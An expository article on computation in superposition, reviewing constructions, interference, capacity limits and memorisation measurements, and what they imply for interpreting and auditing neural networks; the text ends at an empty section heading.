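# What computation in superposition implies for decomposing and auditing neural networks

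## Background: superposition, shared neurons and the tools for taking networks apart

Computation in superposition is a way for a neural network to compute more functions than it has neurons. Each neuron helps compute many functions. This works only when few of the functions matter on any one input, so that the errors they cause in one another stay small. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned by studying its internal parts. It mostly makes their work harder. If each function had its own neurons, they could describe the network by studying one neuron at a time. When functions share neurons, and therefore weights, it is not obvious what the parts are or how removing one affects the others.

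### Layers, weights and ReLUs

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every input by a number of its own (its weight for that input), adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. A simple nonlinear function then acts on the sum. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone. In symbols, the layer computes

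$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $b$ holds the biases, and the weight matrix $W$ has one row per neuron and one column per input. The outputs $a$ are the layer's activations. With $d$ neurons there are $d$ activations, which one can treat as a point in a $d$-dimensional space.

Without a nonlinearity, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix. One ReLU is enough to compute a logical AND. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise.

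A training algorithm sets a network's weights by adjusting them in small steps to lower an error score, the loss, on a large set of examples. Because nobody writes them by hand, someone has to work out afterwards what the weights compute.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Much of interpretability rests on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the activation vector is a sum $a = \sum_k f_k \phi_k$, where $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$ and $\phi_k$ is its direction. Taking the dot product of $a$ with a suitable vector of weights, called a read-off vector, recovers $f_k$. If all the directions are at right angles to one another, each direction serves as its own read-off vector, and the other features don't affect the result. But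 a $d$-dimensional space can have at most $d$ such directions.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference.

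*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small trained networks. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

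Opposite pairs of features are the easiest case to follow. Suppose feature A is at $+1$ on a line and feature B is at $-1$. If the position on the line is $h$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ gives A and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives B, except when both are present and cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

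In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. One feature at full strength therefore produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and $-0.81$ on each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the positive ones, but it also shrinks the true values.

Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. But Shi and colleagues point out that simply rotating perpendicular feature directions also makes neurons polysemantic, even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Elhage and colleagues were also cautious about how far their toy networks resemble large ones.

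### Computing with shared neurons

The toy networks mostly stored features and gave them back. (In one experiment they computed absolute values with shared neurons.) A general recipe for computing new features this way came from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their task takes $m$ features, each on or off, and asks for the AND of every pair, which makes $m(m-1)/2$ outputs. The obvious solution spends one neuron on each pair. Their solution shares neurons, and it goes like this:

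1. For every neuron and every feature, toss a biased coin. With probability $p$ the neuron gets weight 1 for that feature, otherwise weight 0. Each neuron thus takes input from a random subset of the features.
2. Give every neuron a bias of $-1$. A neuron now outputs 0 if at most one feature in its subset is on, 1 if two are on, 2 if three are on, and so forth.
3. To read off the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons that take input from both.

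If both features are on, every neuron in the group outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1. If one or both are off, a neuron in the group fires only if other active features lie in its subset. Because few features are on, few neurons in the group fire by mistake, and averaging over the group reduces their effect.

Hänni and colleagues require each read-off to lie within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. A weaker standard would require only that some cutoff separate the "on" cases from the "off" cases. They show that this is too weak for further computation, because if the gap between the cases can be arbitrarily small, two features can each be separable while no further layer makes their AND separable.

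### A worked example with 1,000 features

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with probability $p = 0.05$. Each neuron then takes input from about 50 features, and so from both members of about 1,250 pairs. There are $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs of features. A neuron takes input from both members of a given pair with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so about 25 neurons do so for each pair. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require 499,500 neurons, about fifty times as many as the 10,000 here.

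Now let some features be on and read off one pair. Suppose exactly one member of the pair is on, so that the correct answer is 0. For every neuron in the group, that one feature already cancels the bias of $-1$, and each further active feature in the neuron's subset adds a full 1 to its output. A further feature lies in the subsets of about 5% of the group, which is 1.25 neurons out of 25. So each one adds about 0.05 to a read-off that should be 0. The errors go on adding up:

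| Further features on | Both members on (correct: 1) | One member on (correct: 0) | Neither on (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

These values are averages. With ten further features on, the readout for a pair with one member on is about 0.5, halfway between "no" and "yes". Eleven active features make 55 true ANDs but nearly 10,900 pairs with one member on, and a cutoff at 0.5 would label roughly half of those pairs true. A cutoff at 1 would do better here, since the readout for true pairs is now about 1.45, but the best cutoff depends on how many features are on. Computation in superposition needs sparsity in the sense that the error grows with the number of active features. With a tolerance of 0.25, only about five further features may be on at once.

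The interference is also less random than the word "noise" suggests. The weights are set at random only once, so the same three features produce the same error on every input where they are active together. For a given pair and third feature, there is about a 28% chance that the weights leave all of the pair's 25 neurons without input from the third feature, in which case that feature causes no error. There is about a 3% chance that four or more of the neurons take input from it, in which case the false reading is 0.16 or higher.

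Lowering $p$ reduces the interference, but it also shrinks the groups in proportion to $p^2$. At $p = 0.02$ a pair would have only 4 neurons on average, and around 9,000 pairs would have none. Halving $p$ while keeping groups of 25 requires four times as many neurons. The error per active feature is $p$, so the number of neurons needed grows as one over the square of the tolerated error.

### What the theorems say as networks grow

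The theorem has the same inverse-square dependence on $\varepsilon$. For a fixed limit on the number of active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that about $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ neurons suffice to compute all pairwise ANDs of $m$ features. This number grows much more slowly with $m$ than the number of ANDs, which grows as $m^2$.

The theorem is about very large $m$, however. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the factor $\log^8 m$, with logarithms to base 2, is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. One neuron per pair would take $5 \times 10^{11}$. If the theorem's unknown constant is set to 1 and the allowed error to 0.1, the shared construction needs more neurons than using one per pair. The worked example avoids this by not using the theorem's connection probability, which is $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$ for $d$ neurons. With natural logarithms that would be about 0.48,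 and every neuron would take input from about half of the features. The example uses 0.05 instead, so its errors are small on average, but the theorem's guarantee for every pair no longer applies.

So far each feature has had an input of its own. In a real network the inputs to a layer would presumably be in superposition already, and the layer would have to work from imperfect read-offs. Hänni and colleagues show that about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are then enough. (Their abstract gives the larger figure $m^{2/3}$, the exponent that returns in their result for deep networks.)

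Depth adds another difficulty, because each layer's errors feed into the next and can grow exponentially. The proposed remedy is to follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which pushes nearly-off values back towards 0 and nearly-on values back towards 1. With this correction, a network about $m^{2/3}s^2$ neurons wide can imitate a logical circuit of width $m$ with at most $s$ values on at any stage, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The network needs two layers for every layer of the circuit. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it deserves a little less confidence than the single-layer theorems.

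*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a different construction, whose outputs are exactly right after rounding when at most two features are active. Allowing $k$ active features increases the resources it needs by a factor of roughly $k\,2^k$, times a logarithm. For ten active features, $k\,2^k$ alone is above 10,000.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study a related question with much sharper answers. They store $m$ features in random directions, give each AND an output unit of its own, and ask how wide the stored vector must be. Output units are free in this accounting, so it measures the cost of sharing the vector, and the number of neurons doesn't enter. For a typical random choice of directions and inputs to give no errors at all, the width has to be about

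$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

when the cutoff is the best possible one. The formula is a limit for large $k$, so small cases are only rough. With ten active features it gives a width of about 1,030 for 1,000 features, which is no saving at all, and about 1,370 for a million features, which is an enormous one. With a hundred active features out of a million the width rises to about 20,600. The number of stored features hardly matters, and the number active at once matters a great deal.

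They also find that keeping the average number of errors low can be harder than avoiding errors entirely in a typical case. Every AND that involves a given feature uses the same read-off value for it, so one bad value can cause errors in a great many ANDs at once. Bad values are rare, but each one causes so many errors that the average stays high. When only a few of very many features are on, bringing the average down to zero takes about twice the width. Anyone making an argument about interference therefore has to state which of these two requirements they mean.

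### Dictionaries, ablation and audits

The recipe produced the weights in the worked example, but in a trained network a researcher has only the weights and activations and has to find the features. The most common tool is a dictionary, a learned list of directions. Researchers run the network on a large amount of data, record the activations at some layer, and fit the dictionary so that each recorded vector is close to a weighted sum of a few directions. They usually do this by training a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder is a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. For the 10,000 activations of the worked example, a good dictionary would need nearly half a million entries, one for each pair of features, and would use 55 of them when eleven features are on. Dictionaries for real networks always leave part of the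 activations unexplained, and this part is called the reconstruction error.

A dictionary describes what is present in the activations, but not what the network uses. To find that out, researchers use ablation, which means removing something and seeing what changes. They may set a neuron to zero, subtract a feature's direction from the activations, or scale down part of the weights. If the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts, the explanation has passed a test that observing activations can't provide. Ablating single neurons is less informative when features share neurons. Deleting one neuron in the worked example affects about 1,250 ANDs, but each loses only one of its roughly 25 neurons, so its read-off drops from 1 to about 0.96. It is hard to tell from such small, widespread changes what the neuron was for.

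Both tools can help audit a network, which means checking whether it contains behaviour that its developers or users would object to. An auditor can test the network from outside, by trying inputs, or look inside it for the parts responsible. Testing from outside can miss rare behaviour, which is common in networks that compute in superposition. If ten of the 1,000 features in the example are on at random, a given pair is on together in about one input out of 11,000. An auditor who looks inside doesn't have to wait for the right input, but needs a way to tell the parts apart.

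### Whether trained networks work this way

The results so far on pairwise ANDs show only what weights could do. It is less settled whether training produces such weights.

Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with purely random weights, using a rule based on the signs of the weights. The layer is untrained, and nothing later in the network uses the ANDs. Reading an AND from a language model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to compute it or uses it, since the result may be one that any wide layer would give.

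Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the pairwise-AND task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The networks learned to share neurons, but in a different pattern from the one in the proofs. Each weight took one of two values, for instance 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and $-0.25$ for the rest, and every neuron contributed to every output.

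For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes: those with the higher weight for both, those with the lower weight for both, and two mixed classes. Adding the outputs of the two unmixed classes, subtracting those of the mixed classes and rescaling gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, apart from interference. The trained networks used this dense arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more inputs on, training tended to produce worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs. Newgas kept the inputs out of superposition and trained a large read-off layer along with the neurons, so his networks had an easier task than a layer in the middle of a language model.

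Researchers also disagree about a network with 50 neurons that seems to compute 100 functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the network's success to noise in the training targets, while *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) finds real sharing of neurons after changing the loss.

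The evidence that language models use superposition is even weaker. The main argument is that sparse autoencoders find so many directions that people can interpret. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which weakens this argument.

The most direct test so far of computation in superposition looks for the error correction that deep constructions need. A network that corrects errors should damp small disturbances, but less so along the directions of real features, which it has to let through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six open models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. At an early layer, they rotated the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its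 output, by increasing angles towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. They then measured how much the vector near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had little effect, but past a certain angle the effect grew quickly.

They then compared candidate feature directions, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", with mixtures of two such directions. The mixtures needed larger turns to produce the same effect, a difference the researchers express as an exponent. With an exponent of 2, the network's response can single out at most as many directions as the vector has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. An exponent above 2 removes that limit. They measured about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting sentences, smaller values above 2 for sparse autoencoder directions, and about 2 for random directions.

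We would expect that if these models correct errors feature by feature, but it doesn't establish that they do. Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, and the two researchers say they can't confirm or rule out such correction without them. A network could also be more sensitive along meaningful directions for reasons unrelated to sharing neurons.

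## How many mechanisms a large model could contain

Pairwise ANDs are about the smallest computations a network could perform. A language model presumably also contains larger mechanisms, such as one that adds two-digit numbers or one that closes brackets in code. If each neuron can take part in many mechanisms, the number of neurons no longer limits how many fit, and the theory suggests that the number of parameters (weights and biases) does instead. A model with a trillion parameters might then have room for anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of mechanisms, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

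### Packing small networks into a large one

In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research replace the ANDs with arbitrary small networks. They combine $T$ separate networks, each with $n$ parameters and its own task, into one large network that does all $T$ tasks. The construction requires that any one input calls for only $k$ of the tasks, with $k$ much smaller than $T$. The other small networks receive an input of zero.

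Every small network has a residual stream of width $d$ and $m$ neurons in each layer. (So $m$ no longer stands for a number of features.) The large network has the same number of layers, a residual stream of width $D$ and $M$ neurons per layer. Both $D$ and $M$ are too small for the small networks to sit side by side, that is, $D < Td$ and $M < Tm$. The construction goes like this:

1. Give each small network a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the large residual stream and write its input there. The stream starts as $\sum_t E_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the input of network $t$ and $E_t$ is a $D \times d$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two such subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other, but not exactly.
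2. At each layer, recover the vector of network $t$ by multiplying the stream by $E_t^\top$, and then apply that network's own input weights.
3. Split the $M$ neurons at random into sets of $m$. Connect each set to network $t$ with probability $p = \frac{m}{M}\log M$. Make a fresh random split for every small network. On average $\log M$ sets are connected to network $t$, so each of its neurons has about $\log M$ copies in the large network.
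4. Average over the copies to get the value of each small neuron, apply the output weights of network $t$, and write the result back into its subspace.

The large network's weights are the sum of the small networks' matrices, so they split into $T$ pieces, one per mechanism.

For example, if $D = M = 100{,}000$ and $d = m = 10$, then $\log M$ is about 11.5, and a given set of neurons is connected to a given small network with probability about 0.00115.

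### Read-in and read-out interference

Sharing the residual stream causes errors when a small network reads its input. Multiplying the stream by $E_t^\top$ gives the vector $a_t$ that network $t$ should receive plus

$$\sum_{s \neq t} E_t^\top E_s a_s,$$

a little of the vector of every other active network. Bushnaq and Mendel call this read-in interference. The entries of $E_t^\top E_s$ have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$. If the active vectors have length at most $a$, and the input weights stretch a vector by a factor of at most $w$, then one active network causes a false signal of about $wa\sqrt{d/D}$ in another. With the numbers above, that is 1% of the largest possible signal.

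One per cent sounds harmless, but the false signals add up at the shared neurons. A large neuron is connected to about $Tp$ small networks, and the weights of each of them pick up something from each of the $k$ active ones, even if the network they belong to is switched off. About $kTp$ false signals meet at one neuron. Because their signs are random, the total grows with the square root of their number:

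$$\varepsilon = O\!\left(wa\sqrt{kT\,\frac{md}{MD}\,\log M}\right).$$

Sharing neurons causes a different error, called read-out interference. A neuron that holds a copy for network $t$ also holds copies for many other networks. If one of those is active, the neuron receives a second signal of full size, and its output is wrong for network $t$. This is why each small neuron needs several copies. In the example, with ten other networks active, each copy has a 1.1% chance of such a collision. About one small neuron in eight has a collision among its 11 or 12 copies, usually just one, which barely changes the average over the copies. As the network gets wider, the chance that any fixed fraction of the copies is wrong approaches zero, as long as $km$ stays far below $M$. Read-in interference therefore sets the limit.

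The limit follows by requiring $\varepsilon$ to stay below $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the most noise that the small networks can tolerate. Solving for $MD$ gives, up to a constant,

$$MD \gtrsim \left(\frac{wa}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)^2 kT\,md\,\log M.$$

The parameter count of the large network is proportional to $MD$. That of a small network is proportional to $md$, with the same factor. So the large network needs about

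$$N = \tilde{O}(kTn)$$

parameters, where the tilde hides the logarithm. Turned around, $T$ is about $N/(kn)$.

The constants matter a lot at realistic sizes. With ten networks active, and with $wa/\varepsilon_{\max}$ and the unknown constant both set to 1, the large network in the example has room for about 870,000 small networks, whose 8.7 million neurons per layer would share its 100,000. But setting $wa/\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 1 allows noise as large as the largest signal. If the small networks tolerate only a tenth as much noise, the number that fit falls by a factor of 100, to 8,700. Those have only 87,000 neurons per layer in total, so each could have its own neuron in the large network.

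### Why the errors grow from layer to layer

The formula for $\varepsilon$ counts the signals of the active networks but leaves out the errors left over from the previous layer, so the calculation is wrong for networks with several layers.

Switching a mechanism off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in place. After one layer, all $T$ mechanisms carry small false activations. In the next layer, all $T$ sets of weights process these and feed the results back into the active mechanisms as noise. This noise is now a sum over all the mechanisms, not just the $k$ active ones, and without some way of removing it, it grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. In superposition $Td$ is larger than $D$, so the factor is above 1. With 870,000 networks in the example, it is about 9.3, and an error of 1% grows to 87% two layers later.

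A repaired construction from June 2025 drops the residual stream, so each layer has $D$ neurons and a mechanism has $d$ neurons in each layer. More importantly, small noise must leave the ReLUs of every inactive mechanism below their thresholds, so that they output exactly zero. A neuron in the large network that no active mechanism uses then stays off, so noise can travel only through the neurons of active mechanisms, which are few.

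The repair also replaces the random assignment of neurons with a planned one. Each small neuron gets several copies at regular intervals, spaced so that two small neurons from different mechanisms never share more than one large neuron. The assignment changes from layer to layer because otherwise mechanisms that interfered with each other in one layer would do so again in the next, and the errors would add up much faster.

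With these changes the typical error of an active mechanism at layer $l$ is about

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,k\,T\,\frac{d^2}{D^2}}$$

from the second layer on. Since $D^2$ is the number of weights in a layer of the large network and $d^2$ the number in a layer of a mechanism, $T$ can still grow in proportion to $N/n$, which is the main claim of the original. The factor $k$ survives too, if a small average error is enough. Keeping the error small in every mechanism on every permitted input costs another factor of $k$, so that the limit becomes about $D^2/(k^2d^2)$, again up to logarithms. Deeper mechanisms also take up more room than their parameter count suggests, because the squared error grows with the number of layers.

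This error is absent in the first layer. The pairwise-AND networks that Newgas trained had a single layer of computing neurons, so nothing in training rewarded suppressing it. Their results therefore don't show how a deep network would handle the error.

### Rotations in a network of 1,000 neurons

The formulas hold for very wide networks. One test of the construction at a modest size used hand-set weights to fit 557 mechanisms in a network 1,000 neurons wide. Each mechanism rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle once per layer if an on-off indicator is 1, and outputs 0 if the indicator is 0. The indicator is there because a plain rotation preserves the length of a small noise vector, and so isn't immune to noise.

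Each mechanism uses four neurons per layer. Two hold the vector, and the other two apply a step function to the indicator to remove small errors. With one ReLU instead of two, an error in the indicator would double at every layer. Altogether, the mechanisms need 2,228 neurons per layer, 2.2 times as many as each layer has.

The packed mechanisms worked only for the first few rotations. An error of 1 in the rotated vector is no better than guessing the average. The average mechanism beat guessing for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one mechanism was active at a time. All 557 mechanisms beat guessing on every input for the first two rotations with one mechanism active, but only for the first rotation with two active. With three active, at least one mechanism failed on some input at the first rotation.

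The errors grew faster than predicted because the noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others.

For these sizes $D^2/d^2$ is 62,500, so 557 mechanisms are less than 1% of the number the formula gives when its constants and logarithms are ignored. The predictions held as long as $Td^2/D^2$ stayed below about 0.004. That allows about 250 mechanisms of four neurons each, the same number that would fit if they shared no neurons. If the same threshold applied to wider networks, the gain from sharing would grow in proportion to the width, reaching tenfold at 10,000 neurons and a hundredfold at 100,000. Nobody has run the test at those widths, and a version with active error correction might do better.

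### Limits that count features

Other results concern how many individual features a layer of a given width can compute. Hänni and colleagues think that a network of width $D$ can store and compute with about $D^2$ features, and say that this is the information-theoretic limit, but they prove only about $D^{1.5}$ for deep networks. Adler and Shavit get close to $D^2$ in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the difference arises because Adler and Shavit force every value to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage, while Hänni and colleagues carry approximate values forward and only reduce the errors.

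Adler and Shavit also use a counting argument to prove an upper limit. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of $F$ pairwise ANDs, with the choice of list depending only on the parameters. The same ANDs can be output in $F!$ different orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter setting. Distinguishing $F!$ settings takes $\log_2 F!$ bits, which is roughly $F \log_2 F$. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At two bits per parameter, the network needs at least nine million parameters, or a square weight matrix about 3,000 wide. In general, if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, a layer of $D$ neurons can compute at most about $D^2/\log D$ features.

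The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected. It also holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is less than one half, because we can consider only functions that differ on enough inputs to remain distinguishable, as in an error-correcting code.

However, much of the 18.5 bits per AND specifies the order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, a million ANDs chosen from the pairs of 10,000 inputs need only about 7 bits each. The bound also applies only to lists that can be chosen freely. The worked example with 1,000 features computes all 499,500 pairwise ANDs, but "every pair" is a single list with a very short description, so the counting argument gives only a tiny lower bound on the number of parameters. A regular family of functions can therefore be far larger than the bound seems to allow.

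The capacity for storage alone is much larger, since it grows exponentially with width. Li and colleagues find an exponential capacity for ANDs as well, at a fixed number $k$ of active features, and show that reliably computing an AND needs no more width than recovering its two inputs. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit, because Li and colleagues don't count the output units toward the width. Each output unit has $D$ incoming weights, so the number of parameters still grows in proportion to the number of ANDs. The capacity they find also depends heavily on the output units' cutoff. Putting it halfway between "off" and "on" instead of at its best value reduces the number of features a layer tolerates from $m$ to $m^{1/4}$, for example from a million to about 32.

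With constants and leftover logarithms set to 1, the limits for a layer 10,000 neurons wide come out as follows:

| Limit | What it counts | Formula | At width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, expected | features computed with | $D^2$ | $10^8$ |
| Adler and Shavit, upper bound | freely chosen output features | $D^2/\log D$ | about $10^7$ |
| Hänni and colleagues, proved for deep networks | values in one stage of a logical circuit | $D^{1.5}$ | $10^6$ |
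| Repaired packing, small error on every input | mechanisms with 10 neurons per layer, 10 active | $D^2/(k^2d^2)$ | $10^4$ |

The ten thousand mechanisms in the last row have 100,000 neurons per layer between them, ten times as many as the layer has.

### Bits per parameter

Bushnaq and Mendel give a simple reason to expect a network's parameters to limit how many operations it can implement. Each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the parameters have to store all those bits. Superposition doesn't increase the amount of information they can store.

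Researchers can measure how much a model's parameters hold by training it on data with no pattern to learn, such as random strings, and finding the point at which more data no longer increases the amount memorised. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found 2 bits per parameter using invented facts, even when they stored each parameter in 8 bits.

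Other measurements differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and measured 2.0 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is a lower bound, because the training runs were short and the measure ignored strings the adapter had only partly learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up the literature as 2 to 4 bits. The figure evidently depends on the data and the training, but a range of roughly 1 to 4 bits is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

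At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 2 to 4 trillion bits. If a mechanism with 10,000 parameters needs as many bits as its own parameters could hold, at most 100 million such mechanisms fit. This information limit is $N/n$, and the packing construction falls short of it by a factor of $k$, the number of mechanisms active at once. More mechanisms could fit if each took fewer bits to describe. For freely chosen pairwise ANDs, at around 35 bits each, the limit is about 90 billion. All of these figures assume that the model stores no memorised facts, which is certainly false for a language model.

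### An estimate for a trillion parameters

The formula $T \approx N/(kn)$ gives very different answers for assumptions that seem equally reasonable. With $N = 10^{12}$:

| Active at once | 1,000 parameters each | 10,000 parameters each | 1,000,000 parameters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | $10^8$ | $10^7$ | $10^5$ |
| $k = 100$ | $10^7$ | $10^6$ | $10^4$ |
| $k = 1{,}000$ | $10^6$ | $10^5$ | $10^3$ |

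The estimated total is a million mechanisms if a hundred are active and each has 10,000 parameters, and a hundred million if ten are active and each has 1,000 parameters. The smaller size and the smaller number active each raise the estimate by a factor of ten.

Only the product $kn$, the total number of parameters in the mechanisms used on one input, matters. A million mechanisms would mean that the model needs only a million parameters, one millionth of its total, to process any one token. A hundred million mechanisms would mean that it needs only 10,000. One may well doubt that predicting each word takes so little computation. If it took a billion parameters, for instance a thousand mechanisms of a million parameters each, the model would have room for only a thousand mechanisms altogether. The estimate therefore rests on a guess about how much of a model's ability a single input uses,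 and nobody has a good measurement of that.

The neglected factors mostly lower the estimates. Limiting noise to a tenth of the signal lowers them by a factor of 100, and the logarithm lowers them by about another factor of 10, so the million becomes a thousand and the hundred million becomes a hundred thousand. If the error has to be small in every mechanism on every input, $k$ is squared in the estimate. The two examples then give 10,000 and 10 million, again ignoring the other factors.

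### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes it, several parallel layers, called experts, replace each feed-forward layer, and a router scores them and applies the highest-scoring few to each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use only a hundred billion for each token. If we count only the active parameters, the formula gives 100,000 and 10 million mechanisms for the two examples, a tenth of what the total would give.

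For stored information, the total parameter count is a better guide than the active count. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) proves that a mixture of $K$ experts can memorise a set of items with roughly $1/K$ of the active parameters a dense model needs. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, using 32 experts reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3 compared with dense models of the same total size, or 1.5 when each fact appeared in training 100 times instead of 1,000. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small language models stored at low precision, points out that only 8.8% of the parameters were active in those experiments, so a capacity tied to active parameters would have dropped about elevenfold.

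The interference argument leads to a similar conclusion for mechanisms, though they are not the same as stored facts. The noise in the packing construction comes largely from the weights of inactive mechanisms, which still process stray signals. The router removes this noise for every expert it doesn't select, because those experts' weights aren't used. Each expert then has to limit only its own interference, and the number of mechanisms adds up across experts. This requires the mechanisms that a token needs to be in experts that the router selects together. Otherwise the model has to keep copies of the same mechanism in several experts, which reduces the number of distinct mechanisms. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction has no router, so all of this is an inference from how the errors arise.

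### Dictionaries with millions of features

Researchers already train dictionaries as large as some of these estimates. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) mention transcoders with tens of millions of features and worry that billions will ultimately be needed. An earlier dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about twelve million features, and Adler and Shavit quote its creators, who thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short".

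Comparing the number of mechanisms with the number of features requires an estimate of how many features each mechanism uses. A mechanism of 10,000 parameters spread over ten layers would have about 22 neurons per layer, or 220 in all. One of 1,000 parameters spread the same way would have about 70 in all. Suppose each of these neurons counts as a feature. A million of the larger mechanisms would then have around 200 million features, and a hundred million of the smaller ones would have 7 billion. Billions of features would therefore fit within the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, but only near the generous end of this range.

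The conversion could fail in either direction. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that the inside of a small network need not consist of one-dimensional features. They also note that a mechanism's steps need not line up with the large network's layers, so one layer might contain many half-finished results that are hard to interpret, and a dictionary would need entries for those too.

Hänni and colleagues suggest scaling dictionary size with the square of the width, in line with their estimate of capacity. For a stream 10,000 wide, that means 100 million entries, each with a direction of 10,000 numbers. The directions alone would need a trillion numbers, as many as the model has parameters. A billion entries would need ten trillion.

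### Why these are ceilings

The figures describe how many mechanisms could fit in a model. Only the bits argument gives a strict upper limit, and it applies only to functions that can be chosen independently. One particular construction achieves $N/(kn)$. Bushnaq and Mendel expect about the same limit to hold for every construction in very wide networks, but they don't prove it, and a better construction might recover part of the factor $k$.

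Trained networks may not contain as many mechanisms as they have room for. Shi and colleagues find no result in the literature guaranteeing that training reaches any of the hand-built constructions. Bushnaq and Mendel say that real networks probably don't work exactly as their construction does. They don't know whether real data is sparse in a way that favors learning many rarely used mechanisms, and they ignore correlations between mechanisms, which could change the best arrangement.

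The true number could also be much lower because tasks can share mechanisms. The construction assumes $T$ unrelated tasks, but much of what a language model knows is related. A model has to produce "Paris" to complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is", and one set of neurons could respond to every prompt that should be completed with "Paris". Thousands of seemingly separate abilities might therefore rely on far fewer general mechanisms. Very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, tentatively support this. It seems rare to find more of the simplest possible pieces in a layer than the layer has neurons, although wider models may contain more.

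Counting would also require agreement on what to count. Shi and colleagues observe that defining a capacity for features that affect behaviour requires specifying what makes two candidates distinct, which interventions are allowed, how large an effect must be to matter, and which behaviours should stay the same.

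## Why dictionaries of features leave part of the activations unexplained

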